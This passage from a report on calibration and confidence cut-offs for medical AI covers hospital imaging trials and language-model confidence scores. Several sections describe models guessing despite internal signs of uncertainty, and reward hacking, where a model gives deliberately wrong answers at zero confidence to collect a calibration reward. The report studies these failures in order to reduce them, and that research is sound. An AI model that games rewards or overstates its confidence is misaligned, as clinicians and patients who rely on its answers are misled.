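The result is a step function that can follow any rising curve. But it also assigns a probability of 1 to every future output scored above 0.9 based on two cases. This is why the method needs more data.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, recalibrated models built from many decision trees on eight yes/no problems, using calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression overfitted the smaller sets. Even very small sets improved the scores. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) likewise found that 50 labelled examples were enough to substantially improve the scores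 of language models answering mathematics questions. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it should need the least data of the three methods.

More flexible methods can make calibration worse when there are many possible answers. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that fits more than 10,000 numbers when there are 100 categories, and it raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. In the nearly 2,000 experiments by Berta and colleagues, smooth functions generally beat methods that sort scores into bins. A hospital with a few hundred labelled cases should probably start with Platt or temperature scaling, and try something more flexible only when it has thousands.

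Fifty cases may be enough to fit a curve, but they are too few to check a strict cut-off. If 2% of outputs score 0.99, a set of 50 contains one such output on average. The curve's value at 0.99 then depends mainly on cases with lower scores and on the assumption that the curve has the right shape.

All three methods also treat the recorded answers as the truth and, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out, assume that each case has a single correct label. If seven of ten dermatologists would call a mole benign and three would call it malignant, a calibration set that stores the majority view records it as "benign". A model that gives such moles a 99% probability of being benign can then pass as calibrated, although 30% of the experts would call them malignant.

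### Recalibrated scores in another hospital

*How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, by Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), tested whether recalibration done with one hospital's data still holds at another hospital. The task was to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral. The researchers took three existing image models, trained a small classifier on top of each with 3,662 photographs from an Indian eye hospital, and fitted a temperature on part of those data. They then applied the models, classifiers and temperatures unchanged to 1,744 photographs from a hospital in Brest, France.

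After temperature scaling, the ECE was between 0.014 and 0.022 on the Indian photographs and between 0.086 and 0.149 on the French ones. All three models were overconfident on the French photographs, by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the range of scores. At a score of 0.95, such a gap would mean that 10% to 20% of answers were wrong, rather than 5%. The temperatures fitted in India hardly helped, lowering the French ECE by 0.004 for one model and 0.014 for another, and raising it by 0.002 for the third.

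The two hospitals differed in cameras, patients, grading and base rate, with 41% of the Indian photographs and 26% of the French ones needing a referral. The lower base rate alone would tend to make the scores for disease too high in France, and temperature scaling has no offset to lower them. The researchers deliberately did not refit anything on French data, so their study does not show how well local recalibration would have worked.

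Hekler and colleagues found that results vary between medical tasks even without a move. Recalibration helped about as much on images of skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less on breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods on the medical images, although isotonic regression had beaten it on ImageNet. A good ECE on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on a hospital's own scans. Calibration can also worsen at a single site as conditions change.

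### Calibration and ranking are different things

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which cases to decline. If it is right 90% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.90, its ECE is zero, but no cut-off can separate its errors from its correct answers. Separating them requires good ranking quality, which means that correct outputs score higher than incorrect ones.

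A milder example from the French test is RETFound, which had the lowest ECE (0.086) but was the worst model at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. Given one random photograph of each kind, it scored the diseased eye higher about 70% of the time, while MedSigLIP, with an ECE of 0.109, did so 92% of the time. Poyrazer and colleagues explain that RETFound's scores were bunched near the middle, which keeps ECE low without making the predictions informative.

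Conversely, recalibration does little to improve the ranking of cases. Suppose an organisation lets the AI decide the 800 highest-scoring cases in every 1,000. If recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, the AI still decides the same 800 cases and makes the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make this point and note some exceptions. Temperature scaling can slightly reorder cases when there are more than two possible answers, because the top score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other answers. Methods that use bins, and isotonic regression wherever its fitted curve is flat, give many cases the same score, so the choice among them becomes arbitrary.

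Recalibration can still change what happens in practice, because it changes which cases fall above or below a given cut-off. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues) tested groups of five models on CT scans for bleeding in the brain. The overall measure of the tradeoff between errors and coverage was 0.0221 with either temperature scaling or isotonic regression, but the cut-off fell at a different point on that tradeoff with each method. With temperature scaling, the system declined 5% of scans and was right on 94.8% of the rest. With isotonic regression, it declined 61% and was right on 97.6% of the rest.

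Whether an organisation needs calibrated scores depends on how it sets the cut-off. The cost-based rules require calibration because their cut-off, 1 − r/L, is a probability, so a score of 0.99 has to mean a 99% chance of being right. Any rule that compares scores from two models also requires it, such as one that passes each case to the model more likely to be right. A rule that accepts the top 80% of cases requires only that the scores rank cases correctly. The same is true for an intensive care unit that can handle two alerts a day and wants them to go to the patients at highest risk.

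Targets for sensitivity or for the selective error rate fall in between. The organisation can try different cut-offs on labelled cases and keep one that meets the target, whether or not the scores can be read as probabilities. The scores must rank cases well to meet the target at a useful coverage, and the labelled cases must resemble the ones the organisation will receive.

Even a cost-based rule needs calibration only near the cut-off. If the hospital requires 90% certainty and finds that answers become 90% reliable at a score of 0.97, it can recalibrate so that 0.97 becomes 0.90, or leave the scores alone and set the cut-off at 0.97. Both select the same cases if reliability rises with the score. Leaving the scores alone is simpler, but recalibrating is safer if doctors see the scores, since they will probably read 0.97 as 97%.

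### Subgroups and single patients

A score can be accurate on average but misleading for a particular group. Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.95 to 1,000 outputs, 900 for scans from a hospital's main scanner and 100 for scans from an old one. If it is right on 864 of the main scanner's scans and 86 of the old scanner's, it is right on 95% overall, so the score looks calibrated. But the error rate is 4% on the main scanner and 14% on the old one. A hospital that accepts errors of up to 5% should not act on this score for patients scanned on the old scanner.

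Developers can check and recalibrate each group separately, but they soon have too little data for each one. Two sexes, four age bands and three scanners already make 24 groups. A more ambitious goal, multicalibration, requires the scores to be calibrated across many overlapping subgroups at once. Rabanser and Papernot describe a practical test based on work by Gollakota and colleagues. The developer trains a second model to predict, from the input, when the first will be wrong. If it predicts errors better than the first model's own scores do, those scores are misleading for some kinds of case. The test can detect this even for kinds of case that nobody had thought to list.

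The same worry, taken further, is an objection to reading any score as an individual patient's probability. Calibration describes the average across all patients who receive the same score. Among patients with a "clear" scored 0.90, the model might be right 99% of the time on half of the images and 81% of the time on the other half. The score is calibrated, since the average is 90%, but it is off by nine percentage points for both groups. A hospital with a cut-off of 0.85 would act on all of these outputs, when it should send the 81% group to a radiologist.

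The objection is correct about what calibration means. How much it counts against using a cut-off depends on whether anyone can tell the two halves apart. If nobody can, 90% is the best estimate available for each patient, and a rule based on it has the lowest expected harm the hospital can achieve with what it knows. If the difference comes from something on record, such as the scanner or an earlier operation, the hospital is ignoring useful information. It could use that information to improve the score, set a separate cut-off, or keep those patients out of the system's scope.

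## Confidence scores from language models

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of answers and give each one a score. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes free text, which comes with no score for how likely it is to be true.

The probabilities a language model produces are probabilities of wordings. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each time it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of that exact sentence. Suppose a nurse asks for the usual dose of a drug, and the model would write "500 mg" with a probability of 0.4, "The usual dose is 500 mg" with 0.3 and "Half a gram" with 0.2. No single wording has a probability above 0.4, yet the model gives the same dose 90% of the time. Length also lowers the probability.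 A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of only 0.12, even if every alternative would have meant the same thing.

Developers therefore have to construct a score, and they have four main ways to do it.

### Token probabilities

If the model has to reply with a single letter, A to D, the probability it assigns to that letter can serve as a confidence score, as in a classifier. For free text, developers can use a method called P(True). The model first answers the question. In a new conversation, the developer shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the letter that stands for "correct" as the score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) averages this probability over both orders of the two options, so that a preference for one letter cancels out.

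This takes only one short extra call, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold. The probabilities also change as developers train the model to be a useful assistant. Moon tested four families of small open models at three stages of this training. The stage that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer raised overconfidence by 9 percentage points on multiple-choice questions.

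P(True) also needs recalibration before anyone can read it as a probability, and the correction may not work on new questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with a cut-off of 0.75, the result was worse than telling the model it could reply "I abstain".

### Stated confidence

The developer can also ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates the percentage as it does any other text, and the percentage matches the model's actual accuracy only if training made it do so.

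Some recent models give fairly good confidence scores. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench* (2026) and calculated each model's Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both released in 2026, each scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

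Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another recent model, which scored 0.367. A model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would score about the same. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so any cut-off from about 30% to 80% would let through almost the same answers.

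The wording of the prompt also affects confidence scores. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text was faithful to its source. Prompts that defined the confidence scale, reserving 95 to 100 for absolute certainty, improved calibration in every model. Editing a prompt may therefore change the scores, so an organisation that does this should recheck its cut-off.

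### Agreement among repeated answers

A third approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and see whether the answers agree. Since the wording will vary, a language model usually has to judge which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy turns the result into a number. The developer groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If they split seven, two and one, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value means low confidence, and the developer still has to convert it before using it in a cost formula.

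Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version on 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores in the paper.

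| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, along with some right ones. It more than doubled the work per question, and taking ten samples would multiply the work by more than ten. Most of the remaining errors are ones the model made twice. If the model has learned a common misconception, it will repeat the mistake in every sample, and the agreement will look like confidence.

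### A predictor trained on internal states

The fourth source is the numbers inside the network. The developer records them as the network writes and trains a small separate model to make a prediction from them. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, did this for a language model that reads reports of spinal MRI scans and judges whether three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels of the lower back. They averaged the 5,120 numbers in the language model's final layer over all its output tokens, and trained a small network to turn the average into a probability that the narrowing was present.

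On 540 test judgements, the calibration error of this probability was 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the probability given in the language model's text. About 95% of the judgements in the dataset were negative, so these figures mostly describe easy cases. When the researchers gave more weight to the rarer high probabilities, the errors were 0.08 and 0.23.

Their system then defers to a person on the cases whose probability is closest to 0.5, and shows them the model's main reasons for and against the diagnosis. Averaged over all possible deferral rates, the system's accuracy on the cases it kept was 99.7% using internal states and 98.8% using stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore ranked cases far better than its calibration suggests, but it still left nearly five times as many errors.

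In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't specialists in spinal disorders judged the 30 most uncertain cases, about 5% of the total. Whenever they disagreed with the model, they saw its reasons and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, but a radiologist might gain less.

Running such a predictor takes little compute. Building one requires labelled cases and access to the network's internals, which rules out most commercial models. A predictor trained on one hospital's reports may also fail on another's, just as the temperatures fitted in India failed in France.

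### Why models guess

A model can contain usable information about its own uncertainty and still answer when it should decline. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step often register internally that a problem has no solution, but answer it anyway.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, first argued in the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that much of the blame lies with how developers grade models. Initial training on large amounts of text makes some errors unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with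 a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns zero, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

On the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the company's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

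The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so t is a confidence target. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 respectively. This is Chow's rule in another form. With t = 0.9, declining earns 1 point less than a right answer and an error earns 10 points less, so the cut-off is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

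### Objections to confidence targets

Some researchers think that no scoring rule can solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that errors are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer. These claims are compatible, because the proof rules out only a model that answers everything correctly. In practice, an organisation has to work out how much coverage it must give up to avoid errors.

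*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises another objection: Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically, so their argument does not show how much incentives matter. If missing knowledge is the larger cause, better grading would produce more refusals but few additional right answers, which could still be worthwhile for safety.

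Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. This matters less for a hospital, which can include one in the instructions sent with every question. A more serious problem is that models may not follow the threshold. In the paper's test, the four models in the table generally declined more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

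Smaller models barely responded to the stated confidence target. With a target of 0.75, Moon's models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models declined questions at a low target and answered the same ones at a higher target, which a model comparing a fixed belief with the target would not do. A high rate of declining is therefore poor evidence that a model is applying the target.

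An organisation can avoid this by keeping the cut-off outside the model. It collects a score by one of the four methods, recalibrates it, and uses ordinary software to compare it with the cut-off. This software applies the cut-off as written, so raising it can never increase coverage, although the score can still be wrong.

### Whether models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram but the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often mentioned the uncertainty in their reasoning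 but still gave a definite final answer. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, models almost never declined when they should have.

The models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The kind of failure is still relevant to anyone setting a cut-off, because a model that invents a weight for the dog can then do the arithmetic correctly, and a confidence score for the arithmetic would be high.

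Newer work tries to train models to produce better confidence scores. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer many questions and state its confidence in each answer, then ranked the answers by confidence. They rewarded the model for right answers and penalized it for wrong ones, with larger rewards and penalties for higher-ranked answers, which directly trains the model to rank right answers above wrong ones.

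The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, 66.0% were right with the study's method, 53.5% with training that also rewarded calibration, and 45.5% with training on correctness alone. But the study's model was much worse calibrated than the one trained for calibration, with a calibration error of 0.24 compared with 0.05.

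A harder test used medical exam questions, which were not in the training data. All three versions got 57% to 59% right when they had to answer every question. The researchers used 1,272 questions to look for a confidence cut-off that would give 75% accuracy, then applied it to 1,273 new ones. The version trained for ranking reached 78.9% accuracy on the new questions it answered, but it answered only 3% of them. The version trained for calibration answered 1.4% and fell short of the target, with 72.2% accuracy. No cut-off reached the target for the version trained on correctness alone.

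These percentages are based on very few answers. Three per cent of 1,273 questions is 38, and the model got 30 of them right. A few more errors would have put it below the target. The result does show that a strict target can leave most questions to people when the model is weak, since they would have had to answer the other 97%. A stronger model should keep far more of them.

Training on confidence can also encourage wrong answers. If the reward depends only on how well the stated confidence matches the outcome, a model can get the full reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) observed this in several models. They mostly declined to answer, which the experiment counted as a wrong answer.

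The calibration training that Luo and colleagues used for comparison removes the incentive to err deliberately by adding a point for being right. A model with a chance p of being right then earns p² on average if it answers and states its confidence honestly, while a deliberate error earns at most zero. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow whatever target the prompt states, with good results on several benchmarks. Moon tried something similar with one small model, but it did not behave consistently at targets it had not seen in training, so relying on this approach without testing would be unwise.

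### Tasks with many steps

The cases so far have each needed one answer, but organisations increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. A hospital's agent might read a referral letter, look up the patient's record, check her medicines, choose a clinic and book an appointment.

If each of 20 steps is 99% reliable and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

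0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If a confidence cut-off limits errors to 1% at each step of a 20-step task, and errors are independent, about 182 in 1,000 such tasks would still contain at least one error. Getting 99% of whole tasks right would require each step to be about 99.95% reliable. The same arithmetic applies to a long report with 20 separate claims.

Failures at different steps are rarely independent, and this can help or hurt. If a task has 20 steps and each step fails in 1% of tasks overall, at least 80% of tasks will be free of errors. The figure could be as high as 99% if the failures all occur in the same few tasks, such as those with an illegible letter. But an early mistake can make later steps fail much more often than they did in testing. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record may also read the medicines correctly and with high confidence, because the score for that step doesn't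 reflect whether the record is the right one. However, an agent that checks its work may notice an error and repair it, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed task.

The chance that an agent declines at least one step also grows with the length of the task. If it passes 5% of steps to a person, only 36% of 20-step tasks will finish without an interruption. The person who takes over then has to work out what the agent has already done.

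It therefore makes sense to set a target for the whole task and measure it on complete tasks. The organisation can calculate a score for the final result and apply the cut-off before any step that is hard to undo, such as sending a prescription. It can also limit which actions the agent may take. Methods for scoring whole tasks are less developed than those for single answers. Luo and colleagues, for example, exclude conversations with several turns because their training requires answers that a program can check.

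## How many errors a cut-off prevents, and how to verify it

### The error-coverage curve

To compare possible cut-offs, an organisation needs cases with known answers that the system did not train on. The organisation sorts these cases by score, accepts them one at a time from the highest score down, and records the selective error rate at each step. Plotting that rate against coverage gives the error-coverage curve, and each cut-off is one point on it.

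Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives enough figures to trace the effect of one cut-off. The model sorts small photographs into ten categories and misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The confidence score is based on entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one category.

| Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective error rate | Error rate among the images added since the row above |
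|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | 42.7% |

Declining the least certain tenth of the images prevents 427 errors, or 60% of the total, but also discards 573 correct answers. Declining the next tenth prevents only 183 more errors. The organisation would also have to decline the 5,000 most certain images to avoid the last 8 errors.

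The last column is the one to compare with the costs. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, Chow's rule accepts only answers with less than a 10% chance of being wrong. The best cut-off then probably lies near 80% coverage, because answers for the images between 80% and 90% coverage are wrong 18% of the time. An organisation that looked only at the overall error rate of 7.1% might wrongly conclude that it needs no cut-off.

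### The gap between real and ideal curves

If the scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, a model that is right on a share a of all cases could decide that share without any errors. Beyond that point it would have only wrong answers left to add. The lowest possible selective error rate at coverage c is therefore

0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a.

Gogulapati's model has an accuracy a of 0.929, so its perfect-ordering bound is an error rate of zero up to 92.9% coverage, 2.2% at 95% and 7.1% at 100%. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the real and ideal curves the selective classification gap, Δ(c). For this model, the gap is 3.1 percentage points at 90% coverage and 1.2 at 80%. The gap is always zero at full coverage, because every prediction is accepted regardless of order.

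They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

Δ(c) ≤ ε(ambiguity) + ε(model) + ε(ranking) + ε(sampling) + ε(other).

The ambiguity term covers cases where the input does not determine the answer. If a certain faint line on an X-ray comes from a collapsed lung in 60% of cases and a fold of skin in the other 40%, even the best possible model will be wrong in 40% of those cases. The model term covers errors that a more capable model would avoid. The ranking term is the accuracy lost when the share c of cases that the scores select differs from the share c on which the model is most likely to be right. The sampling term covers random error from using a finite test set, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The last term covers imperfect training and any difference between the training data and the cases that arrive.

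Part of the gap is permanent because reaching the ideal curve would require knowing in advance which answers will turn out right, and nobody can know that for ambiguous cases.

The formula is more useful for listing causes than for calculating exactly how much each contributes. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, since a larger model often gives better answers and also ranks them better. Their model term can also be zero for a poor model. For yes/no questions, they define it as the average difference between the chance that the model's answer is right and the chance that the true answer is "yes". If every case has a 10% chance of being a "yes" and a model always answers "yes", both chances are 10% and the term is zero. Yet that model is wrong 90% of the time, while one that always answered "no" would be wrong only 10% of the time.

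The experiments do support the list itself. The gap widened when the researchers used simpler models, when they tested on images whose labels people disagreed about, and when a cancer-detection model received images from a different hospital system. In a small test on language models, they compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The larger model answered 74.5% of questions correctly and the smaller 59.6%. The gap, averaged over all coverage levels, was 8.2 percentage points for the larger model and 10.7 for the smaller. The smaller model's gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the noisiest. The researchers sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also includes questions that are hard but not ambiguous.

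Recalibration barely narrows the gap because it hardly changes the order of the cases. In tests on three image networks, temperature scaling, a recalibration method, left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it the most. When the networks disagree about a case, this indicates uncertainty that may not show in a single network's score. Averaging takes about five times as much computation, which a hospital could easily manage for X-rays but a vehicle might not.

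Adding information to a score does not always improve its ranking. Gogulapati also combined the model's confidence with a measure of how far each image was from typical images of its predicted category. Errors among the 5,000 highest-ranked images rose from 8 to 34. That result comes from one model and a simple distance measure, but it is a good reason to redraw the curve after any change to the score.

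### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Software could save radiologists time by automatically clearing some of the many chest X-rays that turn out to be normal. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two radiologists classed 37.2% of the images as unremarkable. The table scales the results at three cut-offs to a hospital with 10,000 images and the same mix of patients.

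| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images cleared | Share of cleared images that are abnormal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 911 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 1,752 | 63 | 3.5% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 1,960 | 126 | 6.0% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 841 more normal images and misses 57 more abnormal ones, or about 15 normal images for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about 3 more normal images for each extra miss.

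At the earlier figure of $20 per review, the first move saves about $18,000, or $320 for each extra miss, and the second saves about $86 per extra miss. A hospital should therefore stay at the strictest of the three cut-offs if it thinks a miss does more than $320 of harm on average. That average has to include many trivial findings, because the study counted any overlooked abnormality as a miss.

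Radiologists also miss some abnormal images. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the society that published the study, the original radiology reports missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 87.2%. At the cut-offs in the table, the tool missed critical findings less often than the reports did. But when the researchers set the tool to the same 87.2% sensitivity, its misses were more serious on average than those in the reports. Plesner suggests this is because radiologists interpret an image with the patient's situation in mind. If so, software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to cause no more harm.

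These numbers are less certain than they look. A sensitivity of 99.9% on 1,231 abnormal images means that the tool missed about one image, so one more miss would have doubled its miss rate. The researchers also set the three cut-offs using the same images they used to report the results. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* cites another Danish study in which a similar tool had a specificity of only 28.0% at about 99.1% sensitivity, compared with 47.1% at 99.0% here. Differences in patients or in the definition of "normal" may explain the gap, but a hospital using such a tool could clear far fewer than 47% of its normal images.

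A hospital can find out by running a silent trial, in which the software analyses every new image but nobody acts on its output. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial on 63,083 X-rays of adults at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The software classified 12,422 images (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%, both lower than at the loosest cut-off in the Danish study. Part of the difference may come from the reference labels, since Storey and colleagues used a program to sort radiologists' written reports into normal and abnormal.

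Experts then reviewed the cases where the software and the reports disagreed, and excluded 412 in which the labelling program had misread the report. They found 31 clinically significant misses, most of which involved subtle or overlapping lesions. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05%, which is the share of all 63,083 images. The rate is 0.25%, or 1 in 400, among the images the software would have cleared, and a hospital needs this figure to judge how safe it is to leave a cleared image unread.

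Even 1 in 400 may be too low, because the experts reviewed only disagreements and would not have found abnormalities that both the software and the radiologist missed. There could be a substantial number of these if British radiologists miss as many findings as were missing from the Danish reports, although many would be minor.

### Clearing low-risk mammograms

Trials in breast screening have been larger. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review, found that automatic clearance removed 20% to 70% of examinations from human reading, depending on the study.

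OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a recent trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, in which researchers assessed each woman's examination in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, software first gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 were counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

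The AI strategy cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6%) without a human reader. It found 228 cancers, against 198 with standard reading, but recalled more women for further tests (5.5% instead of 4.8%). The trial allowed a 5% relative increase in recalls, and the actual increase was 14.8%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that recalls met the trial's non-inferiority standard, which cannot be right given that limit.

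The 30 extra cancers must have been found because radiologists had AI support, since clearing an examination unread can only miss cancers. They are therefore not evidence that automatic clearance is safe. Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. Of these, 11 were in examinations that the software had cleared, and radiologists missed the other 13 even with AI support. If radiologists had read every examination with AI support, they might have found some or all of the 11 as well, but the programme would have given up the reduction in workload.

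ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares those 11 missed cancers with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI (*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, 2026). The like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company also states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

The 11 cancers amount to about 1 in 1,800 cleared examinations. Ten had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, so they were probably subtle. Nine were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional image of the breast, although fewer than half of the women had this type of examination. This may be chance, but it is a reason to check whether tomosynthesis needs its own cut-off. The trial could not count cancers that both strategies missed and that were found before the next screening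 round.

Other evidence is weaker or concerns a different question. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A randomised Swedish trial of 105,915 women did measure cancers that appear between screening rounds, and AI-supported screening was no worse than standard reading on this measure, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. But ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that a radiologist still read every low-risk examination, so the trial did not test automatic clearance.

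### How many cases a guarantee takes

A system that makes no errors in a test can still make errors later. If its true selective error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be while still leaving at least a 5% chance of such a clean result. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound. After 300 accepted cases without an error, an organisation can claim an error rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. With one error among them it needs about 4,700, and with two about 6,300.

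Only accepted cases count towards the total, so software that clears 20% of X-rays has to process about 15,000 labelled images to produce 3,000 cleared ones.

The exact version of this calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which works for any number of errors. It gives an upper bound of about 0.34% for the British trial, which had 31 misses among 12,422 cleared X-rays, and about 0.09% for Córdoba, which had 11 cancers among 19,917 cleared examinations. Both bounds account only for chance, not for misses that nobody could count.

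When a condition is rare, software can miss every case and still have a low selective error rate. The two strategies in Córdoba together found 252 cancers, about 8 per 1,000 women, so clearing every examination unread would have met a 1% target for that rate. The programme should also limit the share of cancers that the software clears. In Córdoba the software cleared 11 of 252, or 4.4%, with an upper bound of about 7%. To show that this share is below 1%, a trial would need about 300 cancers with none cleared, which means screening roughly 37,000 women.

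### Procedures for choosing a cut-off

The 3/n rule applies only if the organisation fixed its cut-off before looking at the test cases. Organisations usually want to use the same cases to choose the cut-off, which requires a stricter calculation because they are testing several cut-offs. If each check has a 5% chance of passing a cut-off that is too loose, the chance that at least one bad cut-off passes grows with the number of checks.

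In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv published an algorithm that allows this. It takes a trained model, its scores, m labelled cases, a target error rate and a permitted failure probability δ, such as 5%.

1. Sort the cases by score and try the cut-off in the middle of the list.
2. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate the exact upper bound. Use δ/k instead of δ, where k is the number of cut-offs the search will try.
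3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower cut-off next. If not, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.
4. After k steps, use the lowest cut-off that passed.

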